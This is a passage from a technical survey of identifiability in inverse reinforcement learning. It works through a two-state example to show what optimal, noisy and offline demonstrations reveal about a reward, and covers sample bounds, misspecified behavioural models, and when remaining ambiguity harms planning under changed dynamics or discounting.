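Skalse and colleagues cover this case by generalising the optimality-preserving transformation. Let $\mathcal{O}$ assign a non-empty set of actions to each state. The change from $R$ to $R'$ is a general optimality-preserving transformation with $\mathcal{O}$ if some function $\Psi$ satisfies the inequality in the original definition, with equality exactly for the actions in $\mathcal{O}(s)$. As before, $\Psi$ is the optimal value function of $R'$, so $\mathcal{O}(s)$ is the set of optimal actions in $s$ under $R'$. Without limits on $\mathcal{O}$, every change of reward would qualify. The data limit $\mathcal{O}$ only in the states the demonstrator visits, where it must give the actions that are optimal under $R$. In all other states, it can give any non-empty set.

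According to the theorem, the trajectories of a maximally supportive optimal policy determine the reward exactly up to these transformations. Unlimited trajectories reveal how often the demonstrator takes each action in each visited state, and therefore which actions are optimal there. They reveal nothing about which actions are optimal in unvisited states.

When the demonstrator starts at B, $\mathcal{O}(B)$ contains only "stay", while $\mathcal{O}(A)$ can contain "stay", "move" or both. The rewards that fit either make MS the only optimal policy, make SS the only optimal policy, or make the two actions equally good at A. If each of the four rewards is drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, about 43% of draws fit this demonstration, compared with 29% when the learner knows all of MS.

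Unlike the theorem for complete policies, this one needs no assumption about choices in states the demonstrator never visits. But the start distribution matters here, because it affects which states the demonstrator visits. With the even start, the demonstrator visits both states, and only the rewards that fit MS remain.

### Why rewards in unvisited states are not wholly free

The demonstrator never goes to A, but its behaviour still constrains the rewards there. It could have gone to A at any time, so the trip cannot be worth more than the path it took. Rewards are completely free only at states the process cannot reach.

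If we raise R1's reward for staying at A from 0 to 100, staying there forever is worth 200, or 100 when discounted by one step. Staying at B is worth 4. Moving from B to A is worth the reward for the move plus 100, so the demonstrator stays at B only if that reward is below −96. If it is −97, for example, the demonstrator never leaves B, and its record is identical to the one under R1. Skalse and colleagues say that the rewards for leaving the demonstrator's path must "compensate" for the value of the states beyond it.

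In the notation used for MS, the demonstrator strictly prefers to stay at B exactly when

$$r_{AS} + r_{BM} < 2r_{BS} \qquad \text{and} \qquad 2r_{BM} < 3r_{BS} - r_{AM}.$$

The left inequality rules out going to A and staying there, and the right one rules out going to A and coming straight back. The right one is also a condition for MS. If moving from B keeps its R1 reward of 0, staying at A can earn anything below 4 per step, compared with a limit of 1.5 when the learner knew that the demonstrator would move at A.

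The penalty could also fall on a later step. Suppose the only way from B to A led through a third state, C, whose only exit was to A. The demonstrator would stay at B as long as the reward for the step from B to C, plus half the reward for the step from C to A, was less than −46. The learner could not tell whether the demonstrator dislikes the first step or the second.

Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, give a matching condition for the weak reading of optimality in tasks with a fixed number of steps. The expert's action must be at least as good as any alternative in every state the expert visits, whatever the decision-maker would do in states the expert never enters.

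### Sampling error and ambiguity

All of this assumes unlimited data. With finite data, the learner has to estimate the dynamics and the demonstrator's choices, and both estimates can be wrong. Skalse and colleagues leave finite samples to future work, but other researchers had already begun to study how many samples a learner needs to estimate the feasible set.

Suppose again that moving from A fails 20% of the time, and that the learner estimates this rate by trying the move. After 100 trials, the estimate is typically off by about 0.04. With the optimal values of R2, which are 10 at A and −2 at B, this error shifts the reward the closed form gives for moving by about 0.24. After 10,000 trials, the shift is about 0.024. Even then, the shortfall for staying at A could still be 0.1, 3 or 3,000. The extra trials let the learner locate the boundary of the feasible set more precisely, but they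 don't make the set smaller.

A theory of sample size therefore has to measure how close the estimated set of rewards is to the true set, not how close the learner is to the true reward. Metelli and colleagues (2023) use the Hausdorff distance, which is the largest distance from any reward in either set to the nearest reward in the other. When it is zero, the learner has found exactly the rewards that fit, but still doesn't know which one the demonstrator has.

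The rewards must also be bounded. Otherwise, any two different cones are infinitely far apart, because a reward that lies in one but outside the other gets further from the other cone without limit as it is scaled up. Metelli and colleagues restrict all rewards to between −1 and 1.

### How many samples the feasible set takes

The most favourable setting gives the learner a generative model, a simulator that it can query about any state and action. Each query returns a random next state and an action from the expert. For tasks of $H$ steps, Metelli and colleagues prove that in the worst case the number of queries must grow at least as fast as

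$$\frac{H^3\,|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|}{\epsilon^2}\Big(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + |\mathcal{S}|\Big),$$

where $\epsilon$ is the Hausdorff distance the learner will accept and $\alpha$ the probability of exceeding it. They also show that querying every state, action and step equally often achieves this rate, up to logarithmic factors. If the dynamics are the same at every step, $H^3$ becomes $H^2$.

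The upper and lower bounds grow at the same rate, but their constants differ widely. For ten states, four actions, twelve steps, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, the lower bound is about 29,000 queries, while the guarantee for equal sampling is about 7 billion. Both figures assume that the learner already knows the expert's policy, so they count only the queries needed to learn the dynamics. The formula is therefore a poor guide to how much data to collect, though it does show how the requirement grows with the size of the problem.

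The factor $|\mathcal{S}|$ inside the brackets comes from estimating the whole set. *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, the 2021 paper that gave the closed form, has a bound without it. For discounted tasks with a simulator, the bound is of order $\gamma^2|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|/((1-\gamma)^4\epsilon^2)$, where $\epsilon$ is the error in $Q^*$. That analysis compares each set with only one chosen reward from the other. For a single reward, the learner needs only the average of one value function over the next states. To cover every reward in the set, it must estimate this average accurately for every possible value function, which requires a good estimate of the whole distribution of next states.

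A different problem is to pick the right reward from a finite list. Komanduru and Honorio (2021) show in *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this can require on the order of $|\mathcal{S}|\log|\mathcal{S}|$ trajectories. Their setting has two actions and rewards that depend only on the state, and the expert's action is better than the other by at least a fixed margin.

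Such a margin can make the feasible set hard to estimate. Metelli and colleagues construct a long task with bounded rewards in which the learner requires every positive shortfall to exceed a fixed size. A tiny error in the estimated dynamics then leaves no reward that fits.

Few learners have a simulator that can start from any state. In *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lindner, Krause and Ramponi (2022) study a learner that must travel to a state before it can learn about it, and can ask the expert for advice along the way. In their example, an expert who prefers a treasure to a carrot may recommend the path to the carrot because the treasure is very hard to reach. A learner that didn't know the paths would misread this recommendation as a preference for the carrot.

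The AceIRL algorithm explores where its uncertainty matters most for policies that could still be optimal. For rewards between 0 and $R_{\max}$, it needs at most on the order of $H^5R_{\max}^2|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|/\epsilon^2$ samples, where $\epsilon$ measures lost value at the start of the task. This matches the bound for equal sampling with a simulator. In a simulated version of the path example, AceIRL took 10,780 samples on average to reach a set level of performance, and random exploration took 17,840. Equal sampling with a simulator took 1,900, so being able to start anywhere is a large advantage even though the worst-case bounds are the same.

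Zhao, Wang and Bai (2023), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, argue that the error measure in AceIRL's analysis does not properly account for mistakes in the estimated dynamics. They construct problems where this measure is zero although the estimated rewards are far from the true ones. Under a stricter measure, their exploring learner needs on the order of $H^4|\mathcal{S}|^2|\mathcal{A}|/\epsilon^2$ episodes when $\epsilon$ is small.

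Data from additional, less skilled experts can reduce ambiguity by ruling out some rewards, but *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) shows that estimating the set of remaining rewards is statistically harder than with one expert.

### Learning from a fixed record

In most applications the learner receives an existing record and can't ask for more. A longer record of the same kind reduces sampling error for the actions it contains, but it will never show where an untried action leads.

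Zhao and colleagues handle untried actions with pessimism, a technique from ordinary reinforcement learning. Their algorithm estimates rewards from the closed form and then subtracts a penalty, which is larger for actions with fewer observations. They evaluate the result along a chosen policy and need on the order of

$$\frac{H^4|\mathcal{S}|^2C^\star}{\epsilon^2}$$

episodes to cover the whole feasible set. $C^\star$ measures how well the record covers the chosen policy, by averaging how much more often that policy takes each action in each state than the recorded behaviour does. If the policy relies on an action that is missing from the record, $C^\star$ is infinite and the guarantee disappears. When the learner sees sampled expert actions, each action the expert uses must also have some minimum probability, or the learner might miss it. Their lower bound for this setting is of order $H^2|\mathcal{S}|C^\star\min(|\mathcal{S}|,|\mathcal{A}|)/\epsilon^2$.

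If the record contains only the expert's own trajectories and the expert's policy is also used for evaluation, then $C^\star$ is 1, and at most about $H^3|\mathcal{S}|^2/\epsilon^2$ episodes are enough. This is a modest number, but the result is also limited, because this evaluation ignores the rewards of actions the expert never takes. Those actions receive the largest penalty, so the learnt reward makes the demonstrator at B appear to hate moving. The penalty helps a planner keep to behaviour seen in the record, but it is no evidence of how the demonstrator feels about A.

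Lazzati and colleagues count a reward as feasible if the expert's policy earns the highest expected return from the start, so the learner need not know what the expert would do in states it never enters. The set of feasible rewards still depends on where every action leads, and they prove that an incomplete record cannot determine it even with infinite samples. They therefore estimate a sub-feasible set, which contains the rewards that are feasible under all dynamics consistent with the record, and a super-feasible set, which contains those that are feasible under at least one. The true feasible set lies between the two, and no learner can find tighter limits from the same data.

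If we change R1 so that moving from B earns 2.25, moving once is worth 2.25 + 1.5 = 3.75. The demonstrator who stays at B gets 4, so the reward fits this behaviour. But a learner who has seen only "stay" doesn't know where moving leads. If it led back to B, moving forever would be worth 4.5, and staying would be a mistake. The reward is therefore in the super-feasible set but not in the sub-feasible one.

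This is an instance of a general result. When the learner sees only a deterministic expert's trajectories, every reward function in the sub-feasible set gives the expert's action an immediate reward at least as high as that of any other action in the same state. So the learner can never be certain of an explanation in which the expert gives up immediate reward for a greater reward later. Lazzati and colleagues remark that this makes IRL similar to behaviour cloning, with the same limitations.

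Data from a more exploratory policy can solve this problem. Once the learner knows from the data that moving leads from B to A, the reward of 2.25 is feasible under all remaining possibilities, because no dynamics at A could make A worth more than 3. In general, if the learner knows that an unused action leads somewhere different from the expert's action, the sub-feasible set includes rewards under which the unused action gives a higher immediate reward than the expert's.

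The two kinds of data need different sample sizes. The expert is deterministic, so one visit to a state reveals its choice there, and the number of expert trajectories doesn't depend on the desired accuracy. If the expert enters its rarest state on 1% of trajectories, about 300 of them give a 95% chance of seeing it there. The exploratory data have to reveal probabilities, and their number grows as $1/\epsilon^2$. The main term in the bound is

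$$\frac{H^3 Z}{\epsilon^2}\,\log\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\Big(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + S_{\max}\Big),$$

where $Z$ is the number of combinations of state, action and step that the exploratory policy can produce, and $S_{\max}$ is the largest number of states it can reach at any one step. The exploratory policy must sometimes take the expert's action in every state the expert visits. Error here is relative to the size of the rewards, which removes the need for a fixed limit on them.

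With finite data, the estimated sub-feasible set may include rewards that don't fit. A second algorithm, PIRLO, prevents this with high probability by allowing for all dynamics close to the estimated ones, but this adds a term that grows with $H^6$. It can then classify any proposed reward as fitting, not fitting or undecided. Lazzati and colleagues tried this on highway driving data with interpretable rewards. Given unlimited data from the demonstrator who stays at B, PIRLO would classify R1 as fitting, along with the reward that gives 100 for staying at A and −97 for moving there.

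## What noisy behaviour shows that optimal behaviour hides

A demonstrator who never makes a mistake gives the learner no way to tell a small mistake from a large one. Most people do make mistakes, and they tend to make a mistake less often when it would lose them more reward. If the learner knows how the frequency of a mistake depends on the reward lost, it can infer the loss from the frequency. In the two-state example, that would settle whether SS ranks above MM.

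### Two models of a noisy demonstrator

A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator takes each action with a probability that grows exponentially with the action's value:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta Q^*(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta Q^*(s,a'))}.$$

The positive number $\beta$ sets how closely the demonstrator's choices follow the values. When $\beta$ is near zero, the demonstrator chooses actions almost at random, and when $\beta$ is large, the demonstrator almost always acts optimally. Skalse and Abate call $\beta$ a temperature, although a higher $\beta$ means less noise.

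A maximum causal entropy (MCE) demonstrator gets a bonus for varying its choices. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big(R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) + \alpha H(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t))\big)\Big],$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive weight and $H$ is the entropy of the choice, which is 0 for a certain action and about 0.69 for a fair coin toss. Exactly one policy achieves the maximum:

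$$\pi(a \mid s) = \exp\big([Q_\alpha(s,a) - V_\alpha(s)]/\alpha\big), \qquad V_\alpha(s) = \alpha \log \sum_a \exp(Q_\alpha(s,a)/\alpha).$$

$Q_\alpha(s,a)$ is the expected reward of the action plus the discounted average of $V_\alpha$ over the next states. These are the usual Bellman equations with a smoothed maximum in place of the ordinary one.

A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator chooses as though all its later choices will be optimal, while an MCE demonstrator allows for its later randomness and prefers states where varying its choices loses little reward. Skalse and Abate give the example of a traveller who takes a direct train instead of a slightly faster route with connections they might miss.

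Under R2, staying at A lowers the return by only 0.1. With $\beta = 1$, a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator stays on 47.5% of its visits to A. With $\alpha = 1$, an MCE demonstrator stays on 57% of them. It takes the worse action more often than the better one because varying its choices loses very little reward at A but a lot at B.

### From frequencies to shortfalls

In the Boltzmann model, dividing the probabilities of two actions in the same state cancels the sum in the denominator. Taking logarithms gives

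$$\log \frac{\pi(a_1 \mid s)}{\pi(a_2 \mid s)} = \beta\,[Q^*(s,a_1) - Q^*(s,a_2)] = \beta\,[\text{shortfall}(s,a_2) - \text{shortfall}(s,a_1)].$$

The learner can estimate the left-hand side, the log-odds of the two actions, by counting how often each action occurs. The most likely action in a state has a shortfall of zero, so comparing it with any other action gives $\beta$ times the other action's shortfall.

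With $\beta = 1$, the three rewards that an optimal demonstrator made indistinguishable now lead to different behaviour.

| Reward | Shortfall of staying at A | Shortfall of moving from B | Stays at A | Moves from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 18.2% | 7.6% |
| R2 | 0.1 | 3 | 47.5% | 4.7% |
| R3 | 3 | 0.1 | 4.7% | 47.5% |

A learner who sees the demonstrator stay on 18.2% of visits to A and move on the other 81.8% calculates $\log(81.8/18.2)$, which is 1.5. The same calculation at B gives 2.5. These numbers fix the shortfalls $\delta$ in the recipe for constructing rewards that fit, leaving only the values $\Psi$ free. Skalse and Abate prove that, in general, the Boltzmann policy determines the reward up to potential shaping and successor-state redistribution. Neither changes the order of policies, so the learner can rank them all.

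If $\beta$ is unknown, the learner can't distinguish R1 with $\beta = 1$ from half of R1 with $\beta = 2$. It can still infer that the two shortfalls are in the ratio 3 to 5. The order of the policies depends only on such ratios, so the learner can still rank SS above MM.

The MCE model needs one more step, because its log-odds are not exactly proportional to the shortfalls. Under R1 with $\alpha = 1$, the demonstrator stays on 19.2% of visits to A and moves on 8.1% of visits to B, which gives log-odds of 1.44 and 2.44. But rearranging the formula for the policy gives

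$$\alpha \log \pi(a \mid s) = \sum_{s'} \tau(s' \mid s,a)\,[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V_\alpha(s') - V_\alpha(s)].$$

The right-hand side is the true expected reward after potential shaping with $V_\alpha$ as the potential. So the learner can use $\alpha \log \pi(a \mid s)$ as its reward. For R1, this gives −1.65 for staying at A, −0.21 for moving from A, −0.08 for staying at B and −2.52 for moving from B. Solving the ordinary planning problem with these four rewards gives shortfalls of 1.5 and 2.5, as under R1. Skalse and Abate's theorems accordingly show the same ambiguity for the MCE model as for the Boltzmann model.

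Noise also reveals behaviour in states that an optimal demonstrator would never enter. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator that starts at B with reward R1 occasionally moves to A, so its trajectories eventually show what it does there.

### How much noise is useful

With unlimited data, the shortfalls can be recovered for any finite $\beta$, but a real record has to contain enough mistakes to estimate how often they occur. At $\beta = 10$, a demonstrator with R1 stays at A about once in 3.3 million visits and moves from B about once in 72 billion. Small shortfalls can still be measured at higher $\beta$ than large ones. At the same $\beta$, a demonstrator with R3 would move from B on 27% of visits. As $\beta$ grows without limit, the mistakes disappear and the demonstrator divides its choices evenly among the optimal actions. This is a maximally supportive optimal policy, and it leaves the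 same ambiguity about the reward. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) excludes deterministic experts from its analysis for this reason.

Too much noise also makes the reward hard to estimate. At $\beta = 1$, a thousand visits to A let the learner estimate the shortfall of 1.5 with a typical error of about 0.08. At $\beta = 0.01$, the demonstrator stays on 49.6% of visits, and the typical error after a thousand visits is about 6, even if the learner knows $\beta$.

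### What remains open in a single environment

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study MCE demonstrators in tasks that never end, with rewards that depend on the state and action. They prove that for any policy with only positive probabilities, and any function $v$ of the states, exactly one reward produces that policy and has $v$ as its value function $V_\alpha$:

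$$R(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} \tau(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s').$$

Counting the unknowns explains the result. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, there are $nk$ unknown rewards. The probabilities in each state sum to 1, so the policy supplies $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, and $n$ unknowns remain. In the two-state example, the learner has two frequencies from which to infer four rewards. It can work out how much worse each mistake is than the better action, but not whether the demonstrator would rather start at A or at B.

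Assuming that the reward depends only on the state can remove this remaining freedom, and noisy behaviour lets the learner test the assumption. In the two-state example, both states offer the same two destinations, so under a state-only reward an MCE demonstrator would go to B equally often from either state. A demonstrator with R1 goes to B on 80.8% of visits to A and 91.9% of visits to B, so the learner can reject a state-only reward. An optimal demonstrator following MS would have given the learner no reason to reject it. If the demonstrator instead went to B on 73% of visits to either state, with $\alpha = 1$, the learner could conclude under the state-only assumption that a step at B earns 2 more than a step at A. Cao and colleagues give exact conditions under which a state-only reward is known up to a constant.

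A fixed deadline can have a similar effect without restricting the reward to states. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) analyses MCE demonstrators in deterministic environments with a known number of steps and one starting state. The reward function stays the same at every step, but the policy may change as the end approaches. The learner can then always recover the total reward of each trajectory up to a constant. Whether it can also recover the reward of each action depends on the environment.

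Suppose a demonstrator with R1 starts at A and has two steps, with $\alpha = 1$. No rewards follow the last step, so the log-odds there equal the differences in immediate reward: moving from A earns 1 more than staying, and staying at B earns 2 more than moving. On the first step, the log-odds of moving from A are 1.41. The extra 0.41 is the discounted difference in value between taking the last step at B and taking it at A. From this the learner can calculate that moving from B earns as much as staying at A. This connects the rewards in the two states, so all four are known up to a single constant. In the endless task, shaping could have hidden this connection, but here it would have to give the final state a value that it doesn't have.

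Kim, Shiragur and colleagues prove that, in environments where every state and action can eventually lead to every other, this works with a long enough deadline exactly when no whole number above 1 divides the length of every loop. One action that leaves the demonstrator in the same state is enough, because it makes a loop of length 1. The researchers advise neuroscientists who want to infer a mouse's rewards to build a maze in which the mouse can stay still.

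Randomness in the environment can prevent the learner from inferring the reward. If every action led to a uniformly random state, an MCE demonstrator that cared only about states would choose every action with equal probability, whatever its reward. Cao and colleagues extend the result to random environments that offer enough actions with sufficiently different effects. The learner must still observe many separate attempts and know how many steps the demonstrator thought were left.

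### When the noise model is wrong

All this extra knowledge depends on the formula that relates how often a mistake is made to how much return it loses. Suppose a demonstrator with R1 takes the optimal action 90% of the time in every state, however much worse the alternative is. Its action frequencies then contain no information about the size of its mistakes. A learner that assumes the Boltzmann model with $\beta = 1$ still infers a shortfall of about 2.2 for both mistakes. It correctly concludes that MS is best, but wrongly concludes that SS and MM are equally good, when SS returns 2 and MM returns 1.

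Skalse and Abate work out how far this pattern extends. They call a model robust to a particular error if a learner that uses the model on the wrong kind of demonstrator still infers an equivalent reward, whatever the true reward is. Under one standard, two rewards are equivalent if they have the same optimal policies. Under the other, they are equivalent if they rank policies in the same order.

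By the first standard, the Boltzmann model still works for many demonstrators that don't fit it. It gives the right optimal policies whenever the demonstrator takes every action with positive probability and its most likely actions in each state are exactly the optimal ones. The learner always assigns the highest value to the most likely action, so the frequencies of the other actions don't affect which policies it considers optimal. Skalse and Abate prove that the condition is also necessary. Where several actions are optimal, the demonstrator must choose them equally often. A commuter who favours one of two equally short routes violates this condition, although the learner's only error is to rule out the other route.

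MCE demonstrators can break the rule more seriously. The one with R2 stays at A on 57% of its visits, so a learner who assumes the Boltzmann model concludes that staying is optimal and chooses SS. The loss from this mistake is only 0.1 here, because the two actions are nearly tied.

Recovering the policy order requires much more. Skalse and Abate prove that the Boltzmann model is robust only to a wrong value of $\beta$, and the MCE model only to a wrong value of $\alpha$. The true $\beta$ may depend on the reward, but it must be the same in every state. Suppose a demonstrator with R1 is attentive at A, with $\beta = 1$, and tired at B, with $\beta = 0.2$. It moves from B on 38% of visits, and the log-odds are 1.5 at A and 0.5 at B. The learner concludes that the mistake at B loses less reward than the mistake at A, and wrongly ranks MM above SS.

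Researchers who learn rewards from people's choices between pairs of AI outputs face the same difficulty. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) points out that the usual methods treat $\beta$ as one fixed measure of overall noise and proposes giving less weight to choices that are more likely to reflect a bias.

### One slip under the optimality model

The optimality model tolerates no misspecification, whether the standard is the policy order or the optimal policies. The only exception is the trivial case of one state and two actions, and it applies only to the policy order. For the optimal policies, this follows because the model assigns one policy to each pattern of optimal actions. If a demonstrator differs from the model but the model can still explain its behaviour, then for some reward the demonstrator follows the policy assigned to a different pattern,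 and the learner infers the wrong pattern.

Suppose a demonstrator with R1 follows MS but stays at A by accident once in a thousand visits. On the strong reading of optimality, the learner must conclude that both actions at A are optimal. This pattern is one of the few that determine the whole policy order, so the learner becomes certain of a false ranking in which SS ties with MS. If it then chooses SS, it earns 2 instead of 3.5. The weak reading also treats every action the demonstrator takes as optimal, so it doesn't avoid the error.

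More data make this worse, because if the demonstrator also slips occasionally at B, a long enough record contains every action in both states, and the learner concludes that all policies are equally good. A learner who assumes the Boltzmann model with $\beta = 1$ would instead infer a shortfall of 6.9 from one stay in a thousand visits. That is far above the true 1.5, but this learner would still conclude that MS is the only optimal policy.

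Some small errors can also mislead a learner that uses the noisy models. Skalse and Abate prove that for any model whose policy changes continuously with the reward, some arbitrarily small changes in behaviour can make the learner infer a reward that ranks policies in nearly the opposite order. Their proof uses rewards very close to zero. If R1 and its reversal are both divided by a thousand, a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with $\beta = 1$ chooses almost evenly under either, and a slight error in the frequencies can make one look like the other. Skalse and Abate expect such rewards to be unlikely in practice. They also find that none of the three models is robust to even small errors in the dynamics or the discount factor, which is a more practical concern.

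Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, also construct small biases that cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. They identify assumptions under which the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the behavioural model. Skalse and Abate object that this work relies on the ordinary distance between reward numbers and leaves open whether one of its main assumptions usually holds.

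Systematic biases are harder to account for than occasional slips. *Human irrationality* (2021) finds, using simulated demonstrators, that a learner does much worse when it wrongly assumes the Boltzmann model than when it knows how the demonstrator is irrational. In one example, a short-sighted demonstrator walks to a nearby reward because it cannot see a better one further away. The learner assumes that the demonstrator saw both and concludes that the nearby reward must be worth nearly as much as the distant one. More walks of the same kind would only strengthen that conclusion.

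### Learning the behavioural model together with the reward

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that, without further assumptions, a learner cannot avoid these errors by inferring the behavioural model and the reward from the same data. The paper calls the behavioural model a "planner" and shows that any reward fits any policy if the planner is chosen to match. MS could come from someone with R1 who plans perfectly, from someone with the reversal of R1 who always picks the worst plan, or from someone with no preferences who follows MS regardless.

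Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations does not exclude the odd ones. Reversing both the reward and the planner adds almost nothing to the length of the description, and a planner that ignores the reward can be simpler than a realistic account of human biases. Watching the person in more environments may not help, because the reversed pair can make the same predictions there too. The learner needs an assumption about how people pursue their goals, which it cannot get from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree about when somebody is being irrational, so they must already share assumptions of this kind.

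Such knowledge can also come from behaviour whose reward is already known, for example because an experimenter set the task. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) trains a model on pairs of behaviour and reward to predict the reward directly from behaviour, without any formula for noise. With enough data, the method makes the best possible use of even very poor demonstrations. But the new demonstrators must behave as the training ones did, which is doubtful if people pursue their own goals differently from goals an experimenter gives them.

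### A test on human data

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, compared two behavioural models on 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people driving on a simulated highway. The standard model assumes entropy-based noise and an unlimited planning horizon. Their alternative lets the number of steps a person plans ahead vary with the situation. On held-out episodes, the standard model's most likely action matched the person's choice 55% of the time in the crossing task and 63% in the driving task. The alternative raised these figures to 65% and 72%.

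The two models' inferred rewards differed less than their predictions might suggest. Their average correlations were about 0.75 for crossing and 0.86 for driving, not far below those between repeated runs of the same model. This is mildly encouraging for the standard model, but nobody knows the participants' true rewards, and both models could share the same error. Two rewards can also be correlated and still rank policies differently. Behaviour cloning, which infers no reward at all, predicted the choices better than either model, with 69% for crossing and 79% for driving, so a model's success at predicting actions is weak evidence that it has found the right reward.

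## When the missing information does harm

A learner may not need to identify the demonstrator's reward. If every reward that fits the data gives the same result for the task at hand, the learner can use any of them. Skalse and colleagues call this ambiguity tolerance. The same data can therefore be enough for one task but not for another. When the data are not enough, processing them further will not help, because nothing computed from the data can rule out a reward that the data allow.

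The test is strict. A single pair of fitting rewards with different results fails it, even if the two results are almost equally good. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object to this, and add that the condition is hard to check outside simple cases. They replace the yes or no with a number. Let $L(r,x)$ be the loss from choosing $x$ if $r$ is the true reward. A cautious learner makes the choice whose worst loss is smallest, and that loss,

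$$\min_x \max_r L(r,x),$$

with $r$ ranging over all rewards that fit, measures how uninformative the data are for the purpose.

### Planning exactly in the same environment

On the strong reading of optimality, all the rewards that fit the behaviour have the same optimal actions in every state. An exact planner that uses R2 or R3 instead of R1 still finds MS, so the ambiguity does no harm. Almost all the data sources that Skalse and colleagues compare are good enough for this use. The exception is a perfectly consistent ranking of trajectories, because knowing that one outcome is better than another does not determine whether the better one is worth risking a worse result.

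On the weak reading, the learner could pick the zero reward, plan with it and end up with SM. The harm comes from trusting a single reward, since the data are still fully informative by Lazzati and Metelli's measure. MS loses nothing under any reward in the feasible set, including the zero reward, so a cautious learner would follow MS.

A different starting point does not matter either, provided the learner knows the whole policy, since MS is optimal from both states. But if the learner has only seen the demonstrator start at B and stay there, its observations also fit the reward that gives 100 for staying at A and −97 for moving there. A planner that uses this reward and starts at A will stay for ever and earn 0 under R1, whereas moving would earn 3. Skalse and colleagues remark that if two environments have very different reachable states, the learned reward will mostly reflect the learning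 algorithm's bias.

### When the planner cannot reach the best policy

Suppose a robot acts for a person whose true reward is R1, but its sensors cannot distinguish A from B. It must behave the same way in both states, so it cannot follow MS, and its only deterministic policies are SS and MM. The learner has chosen R3 after watching the person follow MS. Under R3, MM returns 3.4 and SS only 0.5, so the robot always moves. Under R1, MM returns 1, while SS would have returned 2. Randomising does not help, because the more often the robot moves, the higher its return under R3 and the lower its return under R1.

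The robot found the best policy it could carry out under R3, but R3 ranks SS and MM in the wrong order. A budget or a safety rule can also make the best policy unavailable, and Lazzati and Metelli list planning under a cost limit as a separate use of a learned reward. By their measure, if the learner knows only that neither shortfall exceeds 3, choosing either SS or MM could leave the robot 3 worse off than choosing the other. Tossing a coin at every step limits the possible loss to 1.5, and no other policy available to the robot has a lower limit.

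Planners also fall short for a more ordinary reason, which is that they stop early. Skalse and colleagues caution that practical reinforcement learning algorithms often cannot guarantee the best policy, so it may be prudent to preserve the entire policy order. Since a policy's loss is a weighted sum of its shortfalls,

$$\text{true loss} \;\leq\; \max_{s,a} \frac{\text{true shortfall}(s,a)}{\text{learned shortfall}(s,a)} \times \text{loss under the learned reward},$$

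where the maximum is over the suboptimal actions. With R1 as the truth and R3 as the learned reward, the two ratios are 0.5 for staying at A and 25 for moving from B. A planner that stops within 0.1 of the best return under R3 may therefore lose 2.5 under R1, and MM loses exactly that. An exact planner has no loss to multiply, which is why exact planning is safe. Optimal behaviour puts no upper limit on the ratio. Boltzmann-rational behaviour with a known $\beta$ fixes every ratio at 1.

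### A different discount factor

Someone may want to use the learned reward to plan for a more patient or less patient decision-maker than the one who gave the demonstrations. R1 and R3 both make MS optimal at a discount factor of 0.5. At a general discount factor $\gamma$, staying at B for ever is worth $2/(1-\gamma)$ under either reward. Under R3, moving to A and coming straight back to stay is worth

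$$2.4 + \gamma + \frac{2\gamma^2}{1-\gamma}.$$

The trip is better when $(\gamma - 0.4)(\gamma - 1)$ is positive, that is, when $\gamma$ is below 0.4. R3 then favours MM, while R1 favours MS at every discount factor. At $\gamma = 0.3$, a learner who trusted R3 would choose MM and earn 0.71 under R1, instead of the 2.36 that MS would have earned.

A noisy demonstrator would have exposed R3 but would not reveal potential shaping, whose formula includes the discount factor. Shaping R1 at a discount factor of 0.5, with a potential of 0 at A and 300 at B, gives rewards of 0 for staying at A, 151 for moving from A, −148 for staying at B and −300 for moving from B. At 0.5, a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator behaves exactly as under R1. Going from A to B and straight back earns 151 − 0.5 × 300 = 1, as it did before shaping. At 0.51, the same trip earns 151 − 0.51 × 300 = −2, because the large gain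 and the discounted penalty no longer cancel. The best policy is then to stay at A and leave B at once, which is SM, the worst policy under R1.

Skalse and Abate prove that this can happen with any behavioural model that potential shaping leaves unchanged, including the optimality, Boltzmann and MCE models. If the two discount factors differ at all, and in at least one state the choice of action affects which state comes next, then some rewards that produce the same behaviour at the old discount factor have different optimal policies at the new one. Skalse and Abate also prove that, whatever behaviour the learner has seen, the rewards that fit it include pairs whose STARC distance at the new discount factor is arbitrarily close to 1, the distance between two opposite rewards.

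### Different dynamics

Suppose the learner watches a demonstrator in a version of the two-state example where moving from A slips back to A with probability 0.2. R1 gives 1 for the attempt, whether or not it succeeds. A second reward gives −4 for arriving at B and 21 for slipping. Its average is also 0.8 × (−4) + 0.2 × 21 = 1, so it leads to the same behaviour. If the slipping then stops, moving from A under the second reward earns −4 plus half of the 4 available at B, a total of −2, while staying at A earns 0. A learner that inferred the second reward therefore switches to SS and earns 2 under R1 instead of 3.5.

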